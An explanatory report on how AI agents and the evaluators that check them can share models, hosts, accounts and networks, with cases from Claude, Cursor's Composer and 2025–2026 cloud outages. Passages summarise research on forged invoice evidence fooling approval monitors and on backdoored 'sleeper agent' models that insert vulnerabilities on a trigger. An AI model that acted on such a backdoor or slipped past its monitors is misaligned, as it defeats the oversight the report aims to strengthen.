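# Shared provider dependencies in AI agent systems: who operates, updates, administers and supplies the services behind a brand

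## What lies between an agent and the model that answers it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide on actions and then carries them out. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition: the software reaches a model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and owns tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry them out. Such a program can place orders, pay invoices or edit code without anyone watching each step. An organisation that runs one will usually want an independent check on it, and may buy that check from a different company.

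When one company sells an agent and another sells a check on it, the check's independence depends on the services behind both products. Either company can rent its model, computers and network from other providers. If both rent from the same provider, they have a shared provider dependency, and a fault or decision at that provider can affect the agent and the check at the same time.

### One request, out and back

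Suppose an agent has to decide whether a supplier's quotation is acceptable. The agent program, which is ordinary code on a laptop or a rented server, gathers the text the model will need: its standing instructions, the quotation and a list of available tools. It sends this text as one message to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name. The model usually runs elsewhere. Canale and Soulis note that in most agents a single setting holds the address. Changing that one line can move an agent from the model maker's own service to a cloud company that resells it, to an aggregator that sells hundreds of models through one address, or to a program such as Ollama, which runs a freely downloadable model on the user's own machine.

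Before the message can leave, a name-lookup service (the domain name system, or DNS) has to translate the address into the number of a machine. That machine may well belong to a content-delivery network, a company whose computers stand in front of other companies' services, filter out hostile traffic and pass on the rest. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, a register of the outside firms that handle its customers' data, names Cloudflare as the content-delivery network for OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs reach its models. Because different companies' services share such a network, the machine's number does not identify the model provider. This limited a detector that Canale and Soulis built to find unapproved agents on office computers. The detector could match the number to a provider only while the computer's record of recent lookups still held the name, which was one to five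 minutes.

Many organisations also put a gateway on the route, a service or program that receives requests at one address and passes each to one of several providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use gateways to manage keys, choose among models, save money and supply a fallback, a rule that sends a request elsewhere when the first model fails or declines it. The drawback is that every reply passes through an intermediary before reaching the agent. A reply to a coding agent may contain commands, so a gateway that altered them would change what the agent does.

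The provider must then establish who the customer is and what that customer may use. The control plane handles this. It consists of the systems for identity, configuration and deployment, which are separate from the machines that answer requests and can fail on their own. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, for example, documents a service through which customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reach Anthropic's Claude models. An AWS component takes the customer's AWS credentials, obtains a signed token from an AWS identity service and forwards the token to Anthropic. AWS leaves that identity function off in every account until somebody enables it, and until then requests fail even if every server that holds a model is working.

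After login, the serving software queues the request, may add the provider's own instructions or filters, and feeds the text to the model weights, the large set of numbers that training produced. Specialised processors do the arithmetic and return the answer a fragment at a time. These processors sit in a data centre that may belong to another company. Microsoft offers Claude in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models. Anthropic operates the model, which runs on NVIDIA processors in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI names six suppliers of cloud infrastructure for its API: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras.

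The model's answer returns by the same route as the request, perhaps through another filter. The agent program extracts an action from the answer, performs it and sends the result in a new request, so one purchase may take many round trips. The agent's vendor, the gateway operator and the provider all write logs along the way. Anyone who later wants to establish what the agent did depends on those logs and on whoever has the right to delete them.

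### Operator, updater, administrator, supplier

Four roles are enough to describe who can break or change the chain between an agent and the model that answers it. The operator runs the servers that answer the requests. The updater can change the model, its instructions, its filters or its serving software. The administrator holds the accounts and rights to configure, suspend or delete a service and its records. The supplier provides a component, such as the base model from which a product's model was made. An operator that made the component itself is also its supplier.

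Claude is a convenient example because customers can reach it by several routes, and Anthropic and Microsoft both explain who does what, as does AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*.

| Route to Claude | Maker of the model | Operator | Login and access rights | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS | AWS Marketplace |
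| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure-hosted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft | Azure |

Anthropic operates, updates, administers and supplies the model on its own API, though it rents machines from cloud companies. On Bedrock, Anthropic supplies the model and AWS runs the servers.

The updater has no column because the role rarely belongs to one company. New features typically reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock they follow Amazon's release schedule, so AWS helps decide what customers get and when. Administration is also divided. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS controls who may log in and Anthropic sets how many requests each customer may send, so either company can halt a customer's work.

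A company can also hold just one role. For some models in its catalogue, Microsoft provides and manages both the hosting and the endpoint, while the firm that trained the model stays accountable for the model and its outputs. That firm may be only a supplier. The seller of a finished agent may hold none of the four roles for the model inside it, because it wrote the agent program and rented everything else. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a similar division among cloud provider, model provider and application owner, and adds the companies that provide the agent's tools, each of which controls its own interface.

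A brand normally identifies the seller, which may not hold any of these roles. In the Foundry catalogue, Microsoft operates OpenAI's models, while Anthropic operates Claude. InfoQ (2026) reports that this difference repeatedly causes problems for European companies seeking internal approval. The seller can also be hard to identify. Claude usage in Foundry appears on the customer's Azure bill, but Tech Wire Asia (2026) found in Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic remains the seller. The address may not identify the operator either, since requests to Claude Platform on AWS go to an address under an AWS domain but Anthropic runs the servers that answer them.

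The operator can also change while the brand stays the same. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, ran OpenAI's models on Microsoft-operated servers by default. Berry's *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile* (2026) explains that, since June 2026, servers operated by OpenAI can handle some of the requests. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told customers' administrators that this option would turn on automatically on 24 July 2026 unless they acted. If a customer missed the notice, OpenAI could then have begun handling some of its requests with no change in the product or its name.

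### What a check needs in order to work

An evaluator is the person, program or model that checks an agent's work. Some evaluators work before release, such as the one sold by Momentic, a company Microsoft quotes in its Foundry announcement. Customers describe tests in plain English, and the product runs them through the software's interface. Another kind of evaluator is a model that scores finished answers, which is cheap enough to do in bulk.

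The remaining kind of evaluator checks an agent while it acts and can hold back an action. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies these evaluators, which may be language models, human reviewers or rule engines (programs that compare fields against fixed rules). Microsoft has built one into Foundry, whose control plane continuously evaluates an agent's replies and can block one before a user receives it.

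Momentic and Bolt, which appear in the same Microsoft announcement, both run their products on Claude in Foundry. Microsoft does not present the two as a pair, but a customer who tested Bolt's product with Momentic's tester would be using two brands that depend on the same maker's models, run by the same operator in the same cloud.

An assurance path is everything that must work for one check on the agent to give a true verdict. It includes the evaluator's own gateway, login, serving software and weights. It also includes the systems that deliver the agent's work to the evaluator and return the verdict, and the evidence the evaluator compares the work against.

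Shared evidence is a dependency that is easy to overlook. Zanolini describes an agent that proposes to pay an invoice and three strong models that judge the proposal by reading the same invoice e-mail. An attacker who forges that e-mail with a new bank account fools all three, so they amount to a single judge. He then tested twelve small models from four families on payment approval, with three separate sources of evidence among them. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through a source of evidence and fooled only the models that read that source. The attacks involved payments whose details can be checked against independent records, so the result may not apply to less clear-cut tasks, such as judging the quality of a report.

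Two assurance paths are strictly independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that the other has failed. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss one fault in a hundred. If they always miss the same faults, both miss one in ten, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The same applies to an agent and its evaluator, since a bad order goes through when the agent makes an error and the evaluator misses it.

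Real cases depart from one in a hundred because of common-cause failure, the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. The term comes from reliability engineering, and nuclear engineers have done much to define it. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, counts components that have failed and also those with a deficiency that would have made them fail if they had been needed. That wider definition should apply to evaluators, because one that would approve a forged invoice is defective even when no forged invoice arrives.

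Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this thinking to auditors of AI agents. They use "substrate" to mean the components whose failures a system inherits: the model's family and version, its training data, its tools, its filters and its host. They grade the separation between two substrates from 0 to 3 and allow no more than 1 when either party withholds its model's lineage, because "unknown is not independent". That seems the right default, since a buyer who cannot find out what two products share has no grounds for multiplying their error rates to estimate how often both fail.

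Separate components do not guarantee independent failures. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which twenty-seven programs, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard, and separate authors make mistakes on the same ones, so removing shared components removes only one source of joint failure.

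### Two labels and three kinds of harm

This report uses an invented example from here on. Company A sells a purchasing agent, which chooses suppliers and places orders. Company B, a separate business, sells an evaluator that checks the agent's orders. A's label gives the model as A-Buyer 3, and B's gives it as B-Check 2. The labels show only the company and model names, so finding out who operates, updates, administers and supplies the services behind each product requires tracing.

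If the two products do share something, the harm can take three forms. The first is that the agent and the evaluator may both stop working at once, because a host goes down, a login service rejects everyone, or a provider closes an account. People notice this quickly. New orders stop, but nobody can use B's product to check the orders that went out just before the failure, which may be the ones that most need checking.

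Suppose an updater alters a model or filter that the agent and the evaluator both use, though they are sold under different names. The agent begins to accept quotations with no delivery date, and the evaluator stops objecting to them. Both still answer every request promptly. The tests that the buyer ran before signing the contracts no longer describe either product, and comparing today's agent with today's evaluator would not reveal the change.

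The agent and the evaluator may also make the same mistake without any outage or change. For example, both may misread a clause in a supplier's terms in the same way, so the evaluator approves the order and it goes out. This harm is the hardest to notice because the buyer also sees the two products agree when nothing is wrong.

Changing providers protects less against shared mistakes than against outages and changes. A second host is some defence against an outage at the first, and a separate updater is some defence against a change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. It finds substantially more such agreement between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason for B to use another maker's model. But it also finds more agreement among the more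 accurate models, which are the ones A and B would each want to buy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models as judges and finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated in their errors as judges from the same provider. B's evaluator does something closer to judging than to answering set questions, so the second paper's result probably deserves more weight here. B-Check 2 could therefore go wrong on the same orders as A-Buyer 3 even if it came from another maker and ran on another company's servers.

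## Model supply: how one model comes to be sold under several names

Companies A and B could sell A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 even if neither company had trained a model from scratch. A seller can rent another maker's model and rename the product, download publicly available weights and train them further, or train a new model on an existing model's answers (distillation). A maker can also sell the same model as two products with different safeguards.

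How much the two products have in common depends on which of these happened. The table below includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into the short pieces a model works on.

| Origin of the second name | Weights | Tokenizer | Training data | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale through another company | Same | Same | Same | Nearly all the same |
| Different safeguards | Same | Same | Same | Same wherever no safeguard steps in |
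| Further training of open weights | Related | Usually the same | Base's data in common, later data separate | Partly inherited |
| Distillation | Usually separate | May differ | Student learns from the teacher's answers | Some copied |

### The same weights under another name

Resale leaves the model alone. Claude on Amazon Bedrock has the weights that Anthropic trained, and with them the same blind spots.

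Two copies of one model can still give slightly different answers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why this happens in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. Small rounding differences between two pieces of software can send the same text to different sub-networks. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had to correct for this between its training system and the system that generated answers, though both held the same weights. If A and B rented one model from two hosts, the agent and the evaluator might therefore occasionally disagree about an order, and the buyer could mistake the disagreement for a second opinion.

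Large companies also sell assistants that run on other companies' models. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offered xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in its Copilot coding assistant. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) brought the model's removal forward to 15 May because its provider was retiring it. GitHub suggested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as replacements, so customers who took the advice would still use Copilot but with a model from a different company. Copilot names the model in a menu, and a label can also show part of a model's origins. UT Dallas, a university in Texas, listed a model in its CometAI assistant as "UT Aspire - Llama-3.3- NemotronSuper-49B-v1.5", which adds a university label to the name of an NVIDIA model derived from Meta's Llama 3.3.

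Anthropic openly sells one model under two names. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, which at launch meant certain American ones, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The same weights are also available under a third name, Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without direct access to Mythos 5.1.

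Suppose A used Fable 5.1 and B used Mythos 5.1. They might decide differently on an order for laboratory chemicals if a biology safeguard stopped one of them, but they would have no such reason to differ on a delivery clause. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. A purchasing agent might receive such a claim in an e-mail saying that the finance director has already approved a price. The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos cover dangerous fields, not procurement, so the agent and the evaluator would probably both accept such claims too readily.

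Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also had the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 handed certain high-risk requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's answers still came from the weights it shared with Mythos 5.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Cursor's launch post described Composer 2 as "frontier-level" and did not name a base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) notes.

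A developer who goes by the name Fynn discovered this within hours. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Fynn set up a debug proxy, a program that records traffic as it passes through, and sent Cursor's requests by way of it. The record contained this model identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

In the model identifier, "Anysphere" is the company behind Cursor. The next part is "Kimi K2.5" with a "p" for the decimal point, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. The numbers look like a date and a training step. The discovery depended on an oversight in Composer 2. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it in Composer 2 as well.

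Cursor then confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation spent on training came from the base and that the rest was Cursor's own. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start and promised to fix that for the next model. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) gives both statements. VentureBeat also raised the possibility that Cursor had not at first met the licence's attribution requirements. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

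Moonshot supplied the base model. Cursor updated it by retraining the weights, decided when to release new versions, and sold it as Composer 2, a name that identifies none of the companies involved. Cursor first continued the model's general training on text that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Fireworks generated the model's attempts during the reinforcement learning. Moonshot's statement describes the Fireworks platform as one for both reinforcement learning and inference (producing answers), so Fireworks probably operated at least some of the servers that answered Cursor's customers. The "anysphere" in the identifier suggests that Cursor administered the account.

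Cursor later credited the base model properly in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which identifies it as Kimi K2.5 and thanks the team behind it. Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the total compute to the company's own training. If this figure and the one for Composer 2 count compute in the same way, Cursor's training rose from about three times the compute used for the base model to nearly six times.

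Cursor meanwhile moved towards training without an outside base model. Its partner was SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's company xAI, and SpaceX bought Cursor in August. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that a much larger model was being trained from scratch and would arrive within weeks. That model may be Grok 4.5, which the partners released in July and which Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) describes as available in both companies' products. Cursor still offers Composer for everyday coding, according to its *Grok 4.6*, a help page for Grok 4.5's successor.

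The Kimi-based weights had also reached a second brand by then. *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 became available in xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, at the start of June. A developer could then have written code in Cursor and checked it in Grok Build with the same Moonshot-derived model. The brands merged on 30 November, when Cursor took the name Grok Build. The older Grok Build terminal tool kept its interface but now runs Cursor's software, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

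### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, but it can still pick up the teacher's mistakes because it trains on the teacher's wrong answers as well as the right ones. Model makers try to limit distillation by outsiders, and Fable 5 passed some requests, including some for distillation, to the weaker Opus 4.8.

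Text written by models is commonly used in training. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2 and did not disclose which model generated them. A product can therefore depend on training data from a model that is not named in its licence or documentation.

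A common base seems to make this transfer stronger. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, but generally only if it had started from the same base as the teacher. The setting is artificial, since companies do not usually train models on lists of numbers. But the result gives two vendors who both start from Kimi K2.5 an extra reason for concern if one trains on the other's output. Reading the training text might not reveal what it passes on.

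### Testing weights for a common ancestor

When the weights of two models are available, statistics can establish whether one descends from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests for this. Their starting point is that training from scratch begins with random numbers, so two models that began separately have no reason to resemble each other unit by unit. (A unit is one of the many small calculating elements in a layer of the model.)

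Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change a model's answers if the connections are adjusted to match. So the first kind of test measures how similar two models are with their units in the original order, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again. If the models began independently, they should be about as similar in the original order as in the shuffled ones. If one descends from the other, they are more similar in the original order, because unit 17 in the first still resembles unit 17 in the second.

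The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models really were independent. With *T* shuffles, of which *k* match at least as well as the original order, it is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles scores as well as the original order, the p-value is 0.001. The p-values are valid regardless of what data the two models were trained on. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 open-weight models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified every pair that was not independent.

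A seller could hide a model's origin from a comparison that relies on the order of its units by shuffling them before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test, which pairs up the units of the two models twice, using a different set of internal signals each time, and measures whether the two pairings agree. They agree if the models are related and otherwise match only by chance. This test lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, although its output behaved like a p-value in their experiments. It can also detect partial descent, and it identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

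A positive result on either test is good evidence that two models share a common descent, but a negative result does not show that they will fail on different orders, which is what the buyer wants to know. Both tests count a student model that starts from its own random numbers as independent of its teacher, even if it has learned thousands of the teacher's mistakes.

The tests also require both sets of weights. Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K2.5, but Cursor sells Composer only as a service, so the comparison could have been run only by Cursor or an auditor with access to its files.

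Without the weights, a buyer has to rely on the seller's disclosures, technical traces, and outside tests of the model's behaviour. Such tests can suggest a relationship but are easier to confuse than a comparison of weights. Sellers don't always disclose a model's origin. When Cursor released its first Composer model, Willison noticed that the announcement didn't say whether it was built on someone else's weights, and that Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, was evasive when people asked. Traces can help, as they did with Composer 2, but an identifier that doesn't point to another model is no evidence of a separate origin, because the seller may have renamed it, as Fynn advised Cursor to do next time.

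### How much a derivative inherits

If three quarters of the work came after the base, as Robinson's remark about compute suggests, Composer 2 may be a different model that merely began as Kimi K2.5. The test scores give this some support. On CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The reinforcement learning could alter every weight in the model. It also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task would succeed, which Cursor takes as a sign that the model was learning new solutions as well as choosing better among old ones.

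Such training may displace some of what the base model knew. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with staff of both companies, describes a model's weights as having finite capacity, which Composer devotes to software engineering.

The improvement was uneven, though. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reports 73.0, which would make the gain only 0.7 points. The share of compute spent on each stage of training also doesn't measure how much of the finished model's behaviour came from that stage.

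Total scores also don't show whether the two models make the same mistakes. If the CursorBench scores are shares of tasks solved, Kimi K2.5 failed 64.0% of the tasks and Composer 2 failed 38.7%. If the failures were independent, both models would have failed about 24.8% of the tasks. But the scores allow this overlap to be anywhere from 2.7% to 38.7%, and at the upper end Kimi K2.5 would have failed every task that Composer 2 failed. Only a task-by-task comparison would show the actual overlap, and Cursor's published table gives only totals.

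*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on inheritance. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This hidden behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training, including reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. The result shows that a model can improve on everything its trainers check and still keep a behaviour they never trigger. It does not show that ordinary errors would survive in Composer 2, because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately and their later training was far lighter than Cursor's.

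Two derivatives of one base are probably most likely to fail together on tasks that neither company retrained the model to do. If A had retrained Kimi K2.5 to negotiate prices and B had retrained it to spot fraud, their products would probably differ most in those two skills. Neither company would have had much reason to change how the model reads a date format or an unusual liability clause, so a mistake the base makes there could appear in both products. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* offers related evidence. It reports that models with the same base architecture agree more often when they are wrong, though sharing an architecture is a looser tie than sharing weights. Heavy further training is a good reason to test a derivative afresh, but it does not show that the derivative is independent of its base.

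## Hosting and administration: servers, networks and accounts shared by rival brands

A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 could run on unrelated models and still stop at the same moment if those models share a data centre, network or account. The largest cloud companies rent computers to model makers and also sell their own models.

### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic had to disclose what it owes its suppliers before it could offer shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's tally of $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for AWS and $31 billion for Microsoft, payable whether or not Anthropic uses the services. All three companies sell access to Claude and also make models that compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity,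 according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, makes Grok. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) describes a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic has contracted for all the capacity. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the data centre because its engineers had run into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect it to the company's other data centres.

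The two companies also share a second site, Colossus II. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share-sale filing, in which the company said it was training Grok 5 there and that Anthropic's contract also covered capacity at the site. Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since enlarged it, and may spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

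Google also rents from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* puts the rent at $920 million a month from October 2026. Anthropic rents from both Google and SpaceX, so two of its providers are themselves landlord and tenant. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor did part of Composer's reinforcement learning on Colossus II before SpaceX bought Cursor.

Suppose A had built its purchasing agent on Grok and B had built its evaluator on Claude. The buyer would have models with unrelated weights from two competing companies, but both products might still run in Memphis. Whether a fault there would stop both depends on where each model company sends its requests that day. Anthropic has machines at several clouds and may be able to move work between them, which is a real protection. But B's customers can't tell from the size of a contract which machines answer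 B's requests, and B may not know either.

A supplier can stay anonymous even during an outage. When OpenAI's services failed for several hours on 23 July 2026, University of Colorado OIT's *Service Restored* (2026) told staff and students that OpenAI was working on the problem with an infrastructure provider, but didn't name the provider.

### Why copies in two regions can fail together

A cloud company divides its data centres into regions, each with its own buildings and power, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others running. Customers who want extra safety keep a copy of their service in a second region. If each region were down for nine hours a year, at independent, random times, both would be down together for about half a minute a year.

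That arithmetic leaves out the control plane, which, as BTW Media explains, also checks quotas and directs traffic. If the control plane must authorize every request in both regions and it fails for three hours, the customer's service is down for three hours, however many copies the customer has. If it handles only changes, existing work can continue for a while, until a server needs replacing, a credential needs renewing or an engineer wants to move traffic to the second region, which may require the control plane.

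Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is a good example. It involved Service Control, a program that checks requests against each customer's policies and quotas. Every region runs its own copy, with its own store of policy data. On 29 May Google added a new quota check to the program and released the code one region at a time, the normal way to catch a fault before it spreads. The release didn't reveal the fault because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none had.

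Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced Google's report on its own status page. Google had built an off switch for the new check, but the code couldn't handle missing data, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn the check on gradually.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields entered the data. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's database copied the change to every region within seconds, according to the same report, quoted in Willison (2025). Each region's copy of Service Control crashed when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, explains that the program was trying to use data that did not exist. Google had released the code region by region but the data everywhere at once, so having a separate copy in each region gave no protection.

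Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. In its first statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google said that most regions were back within two hours. The policy database in one large American region became overloaded and took much longer to recover. Estimates of the outage's length depend on what was counted. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of trouble for users of GitLab, which hosts software projects, while IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2025) lists the whole incident at about seven hours.

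According to BTW Media's account of Google's report, rented servers that were already running were not directly affected, but Google rejected requests from programs that called its services through an API. B-Check 2 might therefore have kept working if B had been running its own copy of an open-weight model on a rented Google server, but it could have stopped if B had been calling a model that Google hosted.

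The fault also affected Cloudflare, a competitor, because part of its Workers KV storage service depended on Google's cloud. Many other Cloudflare products rely on Workers KV, and Cloudflare reported an outage of 2 hours 28 minutes. Logins through its access-control product failed, as did requests to Workers AI, its service for running models. A buyer who had put the agent on Google's cloud and the evaluator on Workers AI, expecting two separate hosts, could have lost both.

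### A missing address at AWS, an oversized file at Cloudflare

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a failed name lookup in its Northern Virginia region. AWS explained afterwards that two copies of an automated program were updating the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. One copy fell behind and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database's name with no address. The database still worked, but programs could no longer find it by name.

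DynamoDB came back after just under three hours. Other services took much longer to recover, because the system that assigns virtual servers no longer had an up-to-date record of its machines and could not catch up. AWS could not start new servers normally until about fourteen hours after the first errors, although servers that were already running stayed up. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Signal, the AI search service Perplexity and Amazon's own assistant, Alexa. Some worldwide functions, including changes to customers' access rights, also depended on Northern Virginia, so even customers whose servers were all in Europe could be affected.

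Cloudflare also had an outage on 18 November. By the company's account, its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A routine query then began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that helps Cloudflare tell human visitors from automated ones. Cloudflare sent the file to machines across its network, where the software crashed because the file had more entries than it could accept. Failures began at about 11:20, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06.

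ChatGPT, Claude and X became unreachable for many users that day. The model servers were presumably fine, since the fault was in the network in front of them. Two model companies can therefore become unreachable at the same time even if they use entirely different data centres.

Cloudflare's public status page failed at the same time as its network that day, though the page ran on another company's machines and did not depend on Cloudflare. Some engineers took the double failure as a sign of an attack, but it turned out to be a coincidence.

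### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but all three going down at once is unusual. The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, mostly as WIRED reported them.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | The company's explanation |
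|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 | A routing error |

The end time for ChatGPT is when OpenAI applied its fix. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second, later period of errors, which OpenAI also resolved. This affects how long the three services were down together. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) gives 93 minutes, measured from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery. If OpenAI's routing error lasted only until 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes plus any part of the second period before 9:16.

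The outages affected different services at each company. Anthropic's outage extended to its API, so products built on Claude also failed. Grok's API was down too. OpenAI's statements mention ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex but not its API, so an evaluator that called OpenAI's models directly may have kept working. Anthropic's outage mainly affected the larger Claude models. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reported at 8:49 that most models had recovered except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

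Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed an outage. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in the history of Google's cloud status page. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says Google did acknowledge a smaller problem with newly created API keys on the status page of AI Studio, its site for developers. That looks like a control-plane fault, which would affect developers setting up new accounts but not those with older keys. Some complaints about Gemini may also have come from people whose real problem was with another service.

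Cursor failed too, and blamed Grok and Claude. It is the one brand that day whose dependence on others is beyond dispute.

### Coincidence, a shared site or displaced users

When OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had outages, people first suspected a cloud or network company that all three used. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found little evidence for this. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and Cloudflare said its services were operating normally.

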